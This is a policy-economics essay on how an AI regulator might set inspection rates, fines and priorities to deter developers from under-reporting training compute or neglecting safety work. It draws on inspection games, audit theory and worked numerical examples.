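Suppose a developer has trained a model above the compute threshold and is thinking of reporting a figure below it. By escaping the duties it would gain an amount g. The regulator inspects the report with probability p. An inspection exposes the false figure with probability d, the detection rate, and the developer then pays a fine F. A developer that lies expects to gain g and to lose p × d × F, while an honest one does neither. It therefore complies if

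p × d × F ≥ g, or equivalently p ≥ g / (d × F).

Suppose a false compute report gains the developer g = €10 million, the fine is F = €100 million, and an inspector who looks at a false report recognises it 95% of the time. Then p must be at least 10 / (0.95 × 100), or about 10.5%, which means inspecting roughly one report in ten.

Only the product of the three terms matters, so a regulator can make up for a low value of one by raising another. If the detection rate were half as high, the regulator would have to inspect 21% of reports, and if the fine were twice as high, 5.3% would be enough. But p cannot exceed 100%, so if the gain is larger than d × F, the developer will lie even when it knows that an inspector is coming.

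### When the regulator cannot commit

The calculation assumes that the regulator announces an inspection rate of 10.5% and keeps to it. If every developer complies, inspections cost money and uncover no violations, so the head of the agency will be tempted to move the inspectors to work that produces results. Developers can foresee this, so the threat of inspection no longer deters them. Commitment is the regulator's ability to keep inspecting at the announced rate even when it expects to find nothing.

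Game theorists study the case without commitment as an inspection game, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Let k be the cost of an inspection and V the value to the regulator of catching a violation. With k = 1, V = 20 and the other figures as before, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −85, regulator +18 | Developer +10, regulator 0 |
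| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the developer complies, the regulator would rather save the cost of inspecting. If the regulator doesn't inspect, the developer would rather violate. The regulator would then rather inspect, and the developer would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

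For the regulator, an inspection is worth its cost on average when the violation rate, multiplied by d × V, equals k. The equilibrium violation rate is therefore

k / (d × V) = 1 / (0.95 × 20) = 5.3%.

The regulator would inspect every report if developers violated more often than this, and none if they violated less often. Similarly, the inspection rate must leave developers indifferent between violating and complying, which makes it g / (d × F), again 10.5%. So a regulator that can't commit to an inspection rate in advance inspects as often as one that can, but about one violation still occurs in every 19 reports.

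Raising the fine F does not change the violation rate, which depends on what an inspection costs the regulator and what catching a violation is worth to it. If lawmakers double the fine to 200, the developer needs only half as much inspection to be indifferent between complying and violating, so the inspection rate falls to 5.3% and the violation rate stays the same. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) recounts that the political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in general. Making inspections cheaper would work better for the regulator, since halving the inspection cost k would halve the violation rate to 2.6%.

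The result depends on the inspector gaining nothing from a larger fine. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes catching a violation more valuable. With a gain of 10, a fine of 100 and an inspection cost of 1, their formula gives a violation rate of just under 1%, and doubling the fine lowers it to 0.5%. A regulator that hands its fines to the treasury is closer to Tsebelis's version, though its officials may still value a large case more than a small one.

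The answer also depends on whether the authority commits to its audit rates in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that if it does, higher penalties can only help it. When the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit rate without changing anyone's incentives, and save the cost of the extra audits. Lawmakers who raise fines without requiring the regulator to maintain its inspection rate may therefore get fewer inspections and as many violations as before.

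A legislature can supply some of the commitment, for instance by writing a minimum number of inspections into law or by giving the agency money that it can spend only on inspections. An agency could also let an outside body choose at random which developers to inspect. Each of these measures has a drawback. For example, an inspector who must visit a randomly chosen developer cannot spend that week on one that looks suspicious.

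### Using the report to choose whom to inspect

The model so far assumes that the regulator is equally likely to inspect every report. This wastes inspections, because the developer has nothing to gain by lying in some reports. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed a lender who must pay for an audit to see a borrower's profits, a problem now known as costly state verification. Under the contract he derived, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. A borrower who pays in full gains nothing by lying about profits, so the lender has no reason to audit.

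A compute threshold has the same structure. Reporting a figure above 10^25 FLOP brings duties, so hardly any developer would do it falsely. The regulator can accept those reports and concentrate on the ones below the threshold. A dishonest developer will report a figure just under the threshold, because a comparison with chip-hours tends to miss small understatements. If an inspection detects such a false figure only 30% of the time, the required inspection rate rises from 10.5% to 33%. The regulator should therefore inspect reports just under the threshold about three times as often as very low reports from companies with enough chips for a large run.

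Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how far an authority can take this while never penalising anyone who tells the truth. In their example, students take an exam at home and mark it themselves, and the teacher can then call some of them in for a supervised test. The teacher picks a cutoff, say 40 points out of 100, gives everyone at least that grade and never checks a claim at or below it. Above the cutoff, the chance of a check rises with the claim. If the worst penalty is a grade of zero, the teacher must check half of those who claim 80 points and a fifth of those who claim 50. At these rates, a student who lies gets 40 points on average, which they could have had without lying. If the teacher could impose a grade of −100, the two rates would fall to 22% and 7%.

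The saving requires overgrading the weakest students. The Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates is a similar concession. It gives developers near the threshold some room for error and lets inspectors avoid disputes over small differences.

If the inspection budget is fixed, a developer's chance of being inspected depends on how many others make the same claim. Suppose there are 40 developers, 30 of them above the threshold, and the regulator can carry out three inspections a year. For simplicity, assume that inspections always detect a lie, as Das and colleagues do. If all 40 are honest, only ten claim to be below the threshold, and each has a 30% chance of being inspected. An eleventh developer that made the claim falsely would expect to lose far more than the 10 it would gain. But if all 40 make the claim, each has only a 7.5% chance of being inspected, and the expected fine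 for lying is 7.5, which is less than the gain. So with the same three inspections, the 30 developers above the threshold might all be honest or all lie, depending on what they expect one another to do.

Das and colleagues derive a critical budget above which this danger ends. It equals the number of developers times the gain divided by the penalty, which in the example is 40 × 10/100 = 4 inspections. With four or fewer, general misreporting can sustain itself whatever policy the regulator adopts. With five, each developer would face a 12.5% chance of inspection even if all 40 made the claim, and any of the 30 for which it was false would do better by telling the truth. Adding a fifth inspection could therefore achieve much more than adding a third. The model assumes a very large population of audited parties, so the threshold is approximate for 40 companies.

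### What developers learn when no inspector comes

Developers see whether an inspector turns up but not the inspection rate, so a developer that has heard nothing for some time may conclude that the regulator lacks the staff to inspect. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models this with a firm that does not know which of two inspectors it faces. One has so few resources that it audits at a low, fixed rate. The other has working capacity and can choose how much effort to make, although even its greatest effort does not always lead to an audit.

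In Lukyanov's numerical example, the constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods, and the working inspector audits in 20% at low effort or 80% at high effort. The firm initially thinks it is equally likely to face either inspector, so it expects an audit with a probability of 41% if the working inspector chooses high effort. The firm gains 1 from a violation, but if an audit detects it, which happens 90% of the time, the firm loses that gain and pays a fine of 4. A firm that considers only the current period therefore complies only if it expects an audit with a probability of at least 1 / (0.9 × 5), or about 22%.

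Suppose one period passes without an audit. This would happen 98% of the time with the constrained inspector and only 20% of the time with a working one at full effort. By Bayes' rule, the firm now believes there is an 83% chance that it faces the constrained inspector, and it lowers its expected audit rate to 15%. Violation has become profitable, although neither inspector has lost capacity. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because the working inspector may already be doing all it can and still fail to deter the firm.

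A firm that cares about its future will be slower to violate, because in the model a finding ends the relationship and the firm loses all its later profits. Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence still leads to violation, provided the firm's reputation for honesty is not too strong. The proof requires a silence of 61 periods if the firm values the next period half as much as the present one, and 575 if it values it 90% as much. Violation is certain after that long under the model's assumptions, but it may begin much earlier. For an AI developer that pays a fine and stays in business, the one-period calculation is probably the better guide, though Lukyanov notes that routine penalties of this kind would need a different model.

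An audit that finds nothing interrupts the decline, because it shows the firm that the inspector can come. A regulator therefore has a reason to carry out some inspections that it expects to find nothing. Lukyanov also finds that narrowing the gap between the constrained inspector and the working one helps, even if the average stays the same. If the constrained inspector had a 12% chance of auditing in each period and the working one at most 70%, the firm would still start by expecting a 41% chance of an audit. After one period without an audit it would expect 27%, which is enough to keep it honest. For a small agency, this favours a modest number of inspections that it can sustain every year over a campaign that exhausts its staff.

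### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

The models don't establish whether extra inspections work in practice, but a large experiment outside AI tested this. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that the experiment covered 960 plants, split evenly between treatment and control groups, and that plants averaged about 1.2 inspections each in the year before the study. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from, and statistical checks suggest that they treated the two groups alike.

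Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly. In one comparison in the supplement, about 60% of pollution readings met the standard at plants with no extra inspections. Extra inspections raised that share by 2.5 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A letter reminding plants of their obligations had no significant effect either.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. To measure the value of this targeting, the researchers built a model of the regulator's choices, fitted it to the experiment and simulated alternatives. In the simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator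 reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That estimate depends on the model, whereas the experiment measured the weak effect of the random visits directly.

A further reason may be that the deterrence condition includes a fine for every detected violation, whereas inspections in Gujarat often had no consequences. According to the supplement by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator took no further action at about 83% of the points where it could have done so, and at roughly 70% even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit. Doubling p does little to deter violations when F is usually zero. When the regulator did pursue a plant, it usually took more than one visit. In a sample case, it carried out four inspections and issued two closure orders over nine months before it was satisfied. The k in the inspection game should include all of that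 work.

The experiment suggests that an AI regulator should not spread inspections evenly for the sake of fairness. It can follow leads such as chip purchases, tips from employees, and models that perform too well for their reported compute. But a regulator that inspects only where it expects to find something has given up commitment, and it may never inspect a developer that looks respectable. It should probably make a small, fixed share of its inspections random and use its judgement for the rest. It could also use the random inspections to check how accurate its suspicions are. In Gujarat, the regulator's suspicions were better than chance, but Duflo and colleagues still found its information on pollution poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

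### How well the model fits AI developers

Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants to choose from, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. With so few inspections, a developer can't easily tell whether the regulator is keeping to an announced rate. If ten developers each file one report a year, a rate of 10.5% means about one inspection a year in total. Even if the regulator inspects at exactly that rate, a given developer has a 57% chance of going five years without a visit. The developer could easily conclude that the regulator lacks the capacity to inspect, and it has too few observations to find out. If the regulator published the date of every inspection, including those that find nothing, each developer could learn from the visits to the other nine.

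With only ten compute reports to check, the regulator could also inspect all of them every year. At one million euros per inspection, this would cost ten million, and the problems of commitment and silence would mostly disappear. Whether it should do so depends on what else it could inspect with the money. If it can afford only part of this effort, it has to decide whether to inspect every developer lightly or one thoroughly. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two parties to watch. If the first days of work find most of what there is to find, the inspector should divide the effort between them. If an inspection finds little until it goes deep, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. Dividing the effort is probably better for checking declared training runs against cloud bills, while concentrating it may be better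 for finding undeclared runs in an unfamiliar computing system.

Fines are a more serious problem. The F in the deterrence condition is the amount a developer expects to pay after a finding, which may be far below the amount in the law, because a company can appeal, go bankrupt or keep its assets in another country. If developers expect to pay only half of what the regulator imposes, the required inspection rate in the first example doubles to 21%. Article 101 of the AI Act also caps the fine the Commission can impose on the provider of a general-purpose model at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An inspection rate of under 2% would deter a lie worth €10 million by a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which could be fined up to €600 million. The rate would have to be 70% for a company with a turnover of €200 million, because its maximum fine is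 €15 million.

However, the larger company's gain from a violation is unlikely to stay at €10 million. If a false report let it release a product months before a rival, the gain could exceed €600 million, and then no inspection rate would be high enough. The regulator would need a penalty that grows with the gain, such as an order to withdraw the model. Taking back the gain is not enough by itself, because a developer that can lose only what it gained can still expect to profit from lying unless the regulator inspects every report and never misses a violation.

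The model also assumes that both sides know what counts as a violation. This mostly holds for training compute, because the Commission has published a counting rule. It holds less well near the threshold, where a false figure can fall within the tolerance for honest estimates. An inspector may find the discrepancy but be unable to show that the developer broke a rule, so the detection rate that matters for deterrence is close to zero for such a report.

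An unclear standard also leads to penalties for developers that did nothing wrong. If the false-alarm rate is a, an honest developer expects to pay p × a × F, and honesty becomes less attractive by that amount. The condition changes to

p × (d − a) × F ≥ g.

A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required inspection rate for a compute report only from 10.5% to 11.1%. Deterrence depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and that difference may be small for much safety work.

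## Dividing a fixed inspection budget between compute and safety work

A regulator could inspect every large developer each year if it only had to check compute reports. But the AI Act also requires developers to do safety work, and the same staff have to enforce both sets of duties. There seems to be no published model of how an AI regulator should divide its inspections between the two. This section therefore derives a rule from general audit theory and illustrates it with invented figures.

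### The nearest published models

Most models of AI regulation take inspection for granted or study a single duty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the regulator has a well-designed audit procedure, with large enough fines, at a fixed administrative cost. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI operator has removed the influence of certain data from a model. The auditor chooses how intensively to inspect but has no other duty to fund. Das and colleagues, who derived the critical budget for honest reporting, leave noisy or partial verification to future work, although inspections of safety work are usually both noisy and partial.

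Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares six rules for slowing down AI development and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each. A pause during which all compute serves customers requires the regulator to confirm that no compute trains or improves models. To enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research, the regulator must see how the developer classifies its compute. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe needs outside assessors to estimate the risk itself. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but Gan examines which rules can limit both risk and delay, not how a regulator should pay for the inspections.

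*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) has the closest model, though it is more general. In it, a principal pays several agents for work and has a fixed number of inspectors. Each agent decides how hard to work and whether to take costly safety measures, and an inspection reveals only whether it took the measures. An agent that skips them loses its payment if an inspector comes or if harm occurs. If the payment is 100, the measures cost 10 and skipping them causes harm 2% of the time, the agent takes the measures when the chance of inspection is at least 8.2%.

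In Fallah and Jordan's case study, the agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The principal may then spend its entire budget on the cheap ones and never inspect a large share of the expensive ones. This gives agents a reason to make themselves expensive to inspect, which an AI developer could do by keeping poor records. In the model, the principal can raise an agent's pay to keep it acting safely with less inspection. A regulator normally can't pay developers to comply, so neglecting those that are expensive to inspect would do more damage than it does in the model.

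### A rule for what to inspect first

The deterrence condition gives the inspection rate that a duty needs, p = g / (d × F). If one inspection costs c, then deterring one developer costs p × c on average. Let H be the harm that a violation would do. The harm prevented for each euro spent is

H / (p × c) = (H × d × F) / (g × c).

If the gain g and the fine F are the same for both duties, they don't affect which duty the regulator should inspect first. The regulator should start with the duty that has the largest H × d / c, where H is the harm, d is the detection rate and c is the inspection cost.

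Take a gain of €10 million, a fine of €100 million and the following illustrative values.

| | Compute report | Safety work | Safety work with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of one inspection | €1 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| Required inspection rate | 10.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Average cost of deterring one developer | €0.105 million | €1.67 million | €2.5 million |
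| Harm, relative to a false compute report, at which safety work comes first | – | 15.8 times | 23.8 times |

Inspecting safety work costs five times as much as inspecting compute and finds violations less than a third as often. Safety work therefore takes priority only if neglecting it does more than 15.8 times as much harm as a false compute report, or 23.8 times once false alarms are counted. At an inspection rate of 50%, false alarms would also cost each honest developer an average of €5 million a year in undeserved fines, half of what it could gain by neglecting safety work.

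If inspections detected fewer than 10% of violations in safety work, even a developer sure of being inspected would not be deterred. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the minimum detection rate is 20%. Below these levels, hiring more inspectors of the same quality would not help, and the regulator would need better inspections or a larger fine.

How much the order matters depends on the budget. Suppose ten developers have both duties and the regulator can spend €10 million a year. Deterring all ten from false compute reports takes about €1.05 million, and the rest is enough to deter five of them from neglecting safety work. If the regulator began with safety work, it could deter six but would have nothing left for compute. The choice is therefore between ten honest compute reports and one more developer that does its safety work. With a budget of only €1 million, the regulator could deter nine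 developers from false compute reports but none from neglecting safety work.

The assumption of equal gains is doubtful. If cutting safety work short let a developer release a model months earlier, it might gain €30 million. The regulator would then have to inspect every such developer, and safety work would come first only if neglect did 47.5 times the harm. The more tempting violation gets a lower priority because it is more expensive to deter, which seems perverse. A legislature can correct this by setting a higher fine for the more profitable violation.

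Harm is the least certain term in the formula. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. In simulations from a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the benefit depends on the assumed starting risk. Moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another, and both starting figures are judgements. A regulator can still use the rule without an exact figure for harm, since it only has to decide whether neglected safety work is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false compute report.

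The formula also shows what a more thorough inspection is worth. If better-trained inspectors raised the detection rate for safety work from 30% to 60%, the regulator would need half as many inspections and could pay up to twice as much for each. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, it could pay up to two and a half times as much. But a regulator rewarded for catching violators may not invest in this training. *Both eyes open* (2023) models competing private regulators. In the model, AI companies behave safely when they face a regulator with good detection, so that regulator earns no bounties and stops investing. This is a reason to fund inspectors' training directly instead of from the fines they collect.

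### Why thin coverage can deter nobody

Suppose the regulator has €10 million to inspect safety work alone, which pays for two inspections a year. If it chooses at random among ten developers, each has a 20% chance of being inspected and an expected fine of €6 million for neglect. Since a developer gains €10 million from neglect, none of the ten has a reason to comply. If the regulator instead uses the same two inspections on developers chosen at random from only six of the ten, each of the six faces a 33% chance and complies.

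The six have to know they are in the group. A developer that knew only that the regulator had chosen six out of ten would again expect a 20% chance of inspection and neglect the work. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion about speeding. When police are few, they should tell drivers which roads they patrol, because drivers will at least obey the limit there. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, they should keep their locations secret so that drivers obey everywhere. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), states more generally that incentives should be concentrated on those for whom acting is burdensome.

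In the AI example, the change comes at 3.3 inspections a year. With four inspections, choosing at random among the ten developers gives each a 40% chance of being inspected, and all ten comply. Announcing the four in advance would then be a mistake, because the other six would know they wouldn't be inspected.

Police forces also concentrate their efforts in certain periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives. They found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data, which they also used to estimate how much additional policing deters speeding. An earlier version, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2003), describes crackdowns as temporary and announced in advance. An AI regulator could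 similarly announce a new group of developers for closer inspection each year.

Whether it helps to concentrate inspections on a few developers depends on how much developers' gains from neglect differ. Suppose five would gain €5 million each and five would gain €15 million each, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Spreading two inspections over all ten gives each developer an expected fine of €6 million, which deters only the five with the smaller gain. Deterring the others would require a 50% chance of inspection, which the regulator could apply to only four developers. An even spread is therefore slightly better, since it deters five developers instead of four.

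Concentrating inspections is also riskier with AI developers than with roads, because one developer outside the announced group could cause most of the harm that the duties exist to prevent, whereas a few drivers speeding on an unpatrolled road do limited harm. The regulator should therefore keep the developers whose neglect would be most harmful in the group every year and rotate only the others. It would also have to explain publicly why it was leaving some companies uninspected. Another objection, from a research brief by the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, is that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and violators can hide what they do. The regulator can answer much of this objection by announcing the group but keeping the date and subject of each inspection secret.

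Inspections can also cover too little of a single developer's work. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of detecting a fault in a control it checks. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. Repeated audits help less when the fault is a careless test before a model's release, since the model may have been in use for two years by the third audit.

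Whether better detection or wider coverage helps more depends on the starting point. The book concludes that auditors should improve detection or targeting rather than hire more auditors, but in its example, perfect detection would raise the chance of finding the fault only to 40%, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. Its case for better detection rests on automated checks that cost almost nothing to repeat. A regulator has much more to gain from better inspections of safety work, where detection starts at perhaps 30%, than of compute reports, where detection is already high and wider coverage helps more.

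### When an inspector can check only one claim

An inspector with a few weeks at a developer may have time to examine only one part of its safety work. Economists have studied this as a problem of persuasion, in which a speaker makes a claim with several aspects and the listener can check only one. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004) and Gabriel Carroll and Georgy Egorov (2019) published models of this kind. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) places both among models of limited verification, which specify the facts a listener can check. The listener can decide which aspect to check based on what the speaker says.

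Suppose a regulator wants to approve a model only if the developer did good work in at least two of three areas: tests for help with biological weapons, tests for help with cyberattacks, and protection of the model against theft. Assume for now that checks are always accurate. If the inspector checks one area at random and approves the model if the work there is good, the inspector will wrongly reject a developer with two good areas a third of the time, and will wrongly approve a developer with only one good area equally often.

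The regulator could instead ask the developer to name two areas in which its work was good, and have the inspector check one at random. A developer with two good areas names them and always passes, so wrongful refusals disappear. A developer with only one has to make a false claim, which the inspector finds half the time. This dishonest developer now passes half the time instead of a third, but the regulator can fine it for the false claim. If the fine is €100 million and the gain from passing is €10 million, lying is unprofitable even if inspectors recognise a false claim only 30% of the time when they check it, because the expected fine is still €15 million.

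This advantage disappears if the developer makes many claims. If it names four areas, only one of them falsely, the inspector has a 25% chance of checking the false one, and the expected fine falls to €7.5 million. A regulator that can check only one claim should therefore ask for a few specific ones. For example, a developer may argue that its model is safe because it cannot help build a weapon, or because safeguards stop it from doing so. The inspector can repeat the capability tests to check the first argument, or try to defeat the safeguards to check the second.

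Letting the developer freely choose the subject of its claims would be a mistake. Lipnowski and Ravid analyse a listener who cannot check anything and can act on only a few issues. In one of their examples, a firm has two products. The owner cares mainly about the budget for the first, while the manager, who knows the right figures, cares mainly about the total. If the owner asks only about the first product, the manager has a reason to inflate its figure when the second needs more money. The manager can report the total honestly, but that isn't what the owner most wants to know. In their model, only the speaker's priorities determine which issues the two can discuss truthfully. This holds even though both want the same ideal decision, whereas a developer trying to avoid a duty wants a different decision from the regulator. The regulator should at least write the list from which the developer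 picks its claims, so that every claim on it is worth checking.

### A compute report as the gate to other duties

The priority rule treats a false compute report and neglected safety work as separate violations. But under the AI Act, a developer that reports compute below the threshold can avoid the heavier safety duties, so the harm from a false report includes the harm from any safety work the developer then skips.

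The size of this effect depends on how many developers the duties influence. Suppose they lead a share s of developers to do safety work that they would otherwise neglect, and that neglect at one developer does harm H. A false compute report then does harm of s × H on average, even if the figure itself matters to nobody. With the illustrative costs and detection rates, compute inspections come first if

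s × H × 0.95 / 1 > H × 0.3 / 5, or s > 6.3%.

The duties have to change the behaviour of only about one developer in 16 for the regulator to check compute first.

A developer probably gains more by escaping every safety duty than by neglecting one, which weakens this result. If a false compute report gained the developer €50 million, the regulator would have to inspect 53% of the reports in question, and the share s would have to exceed 32%. Deterring one developer would still cost only €0.53 million, less than a third of the cost for safety work.

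A legislature can reduce the gain from under-reporting by also applying some basic safety duties to developers below the threshold. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, finds something similar in a general model that is not about AI. The regulator in the model can buy its own measurements, pay for certification or rely on reports backed by random audits. When it relies on audited reports, the best charge on the risky activity is higher if audits are more expensive, because the cost of deterring false reports rises with the amount of that activity the regulator allows.

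Compute inspections have little value unless the regulator also inspects some safety work. If it never did, developers inclined to neglect safety work would do so whether or not the duties applied to them. The share s would be close to zero, and an honest compute report would only put the developer on a list.

Compute inspections are most useful for developers just under the threshold. For a company known to train the largest models, regulators should therefore spend most of the money on inspecting its safety work. A single ranking of components for the whole industry would not account for this difference.

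Finally, the 95% detection rate and the €1 million cost are plausible only for training runs that the developer has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing international agreements, finds that detecting hidden computing capacity becomes intractable as the facility needed to reach a given capability shrinks. Ansari notes that physical inspections of data centres are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of chip samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception. They consider that level not yet feasible. If a search for undeclared compute cost €5 million and succeeded 20% of the time, the detection rate per €1 million would be 0.04, lower than the 0.06 for safety work, so the case for checking compute first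 does not automatically extend to searches for hidden runs.

### What verified compute leaves unknown

Even accurate compute reports would not show a regulator whether a developer had done its safety work well. They might not even show how much compute that work had received, because safety research is hard to tell from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI. To find out where that 20% went, an inspector would have needed OpenAI's own classification of its research.

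Even if an inspector could solve the classification problem and account for every chip-hour, the risk would still depend on how productive the safety research was. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the rule allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times to comply. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months, even if the developer devoted all its compute to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for development, but the compute records could be identical.

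The more serious objection to ranking components separately is that the priority rule counts only the violations that inspections deter, and leaves out what a regulator learns. Inspectors who examine safety work at several developers can compare their methods and may get better at recognising poor work, which would raise the detection rate in later years. A regulator that always put compute first and had no money left would never gain that experience. This is a good reason to reserve part of the budget for safety work from the start. With €10 million, the regulator could do so without cutting any compute checks, which need only about a tenth of the money. With €1 million, it would have to give up most of its compute checks to fund part of one safety inspection, and would probably do better to ask for a larger budget.

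### The price of verifying safety research in an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause advanced AI, and estimates what happens when inspectors have to verify safety research as well as the halt to development. Its inputs are illustrative, but the model is useful here because it compares the benefit of verified safety research with the cost of monitoring.

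In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped while the follower secretly continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. To deter this, monitoring must have a high enough chance of detecting the follower's work within those 12 months. A 32% chance is enough, because a country that is caught falls back into a damaging race. Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, and will pay no more than it gains from cooperation.

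Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years. This leaves less time to respond, so monitoring has to be more intensive. After month 18.9, deterrence costs more than the countries are willing to spend, and the agreement is no longer sustainable.

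Gan then adds a verified commitment that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries are willing to pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The agreement now lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring without adding safety research extends it further, to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

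The gain from verified safety research disappears if verifying it raises the cost of monitoring by 27% or more. Gan suggests that the extra cost could be small if the inspectors who verify the pause also cover the safety programme. This is plausible if they only have to confirm that the programme exists and has the promised staff and chips, but much less plausible if they have to judge the quality of the research. In the illustrative example for a domestic regulator, deterring neglect of safety work costs almost 16 times as much as deterring a false compute report. Gan assumes that every finding is true and includes no separate detection rate for safety research, so the model leaves out the two features that make safety work expensive to inspect.

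The dates also depend heavily on the inputs. The main example assumes milder risks than the takeoff scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the paper. Under the takeoff scenario's risks, the agreement is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, the agreement is never sustainable at the baseline cost of monitoring.

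Deterrence in this model also falls well short of prevention. A country that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either country would pay for. Likewise, in the domestic example, an inspection rate of 10.5% is enough to deter a developer that weighs the gain against the fine, but it would catch only one in ten of those that lied anyway. For a violation that could do irreversible harm, a regulator may need to inspect much more often than deterrence requires.

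A domestic regulator does not need developers to consent to inspections, so its inspections are limited by its budget rather than by the amount the countries are willing to pay. But it has a similar shortage of time, because an inspection of safety tests is most useful before the developer releases the model. If developers halve the time between finishing a model and releasing it, the regulator has to monitor them twice as intensively to have the same chance of finding a problem before release.

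## How developers respond when only part of their work is checked

A developer draws on the same staff, chips and management attention for compute reports and safety work. If the regulator penalises failures only in the part it can check, the developer may move effort to that part from the rest. The priority rule for dividing an inspection budget leaves out this effect because it treats inspecting one part as having no impact on the other.

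### Measured and unmeasured effort

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. The model also fits a developer whose regulator can check only part of its work.

Let a be the effort that the regulator can measure, such as running a required set of tests, and b the effort that it cannot, such as following up a strange result that no rule mentions. The developer receives a reward r for each unit of a. This reward is mostly the fines it avoids, so r rises when the regulator inspects more often or raises the fine. Nobody rewards b, but the developer has its own reasons to do some of it, because its staff care about safety and an accident would be expensive. Let the strength of that motive be 1.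 If effort costs (a² + b²)/2 + c·a·b, the developer chooses a and b to maximise

r·a + b − (a² + b²)/2 − c·a·b.

At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings in exactly what it costs, so r = a + c·b and 1 = b + c·a. Solving the two equations gives

a = (r − c)/(1 − c²) and b = (1 − c·r)/(1 − c²).

The number c describes how doing more of one task affects the difficulty of the other. A positive c means the other task gets harder, as when both need the same people, and a negative c means it gets easier.

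| | Reward r | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (c = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Tasks are independent (c = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tasks support each other (c = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 doubles the measured effort and halves the unmeasured effort. At a reward of 2, the developer does no unmeasured work. When the tasks support each other, the same increase in the reward also raises unmeasured effort. The inspector sees only measured effort, which rises in all three cases, so the inspection results can't show whether the rest of the work got better or worse.

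Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can measure only one of two competing tasks should reward that task only weakly, and sometimes should pay a fixed wage instead. In the basic audit model, by contrast, a stronger threat never makes a developer behave worse.

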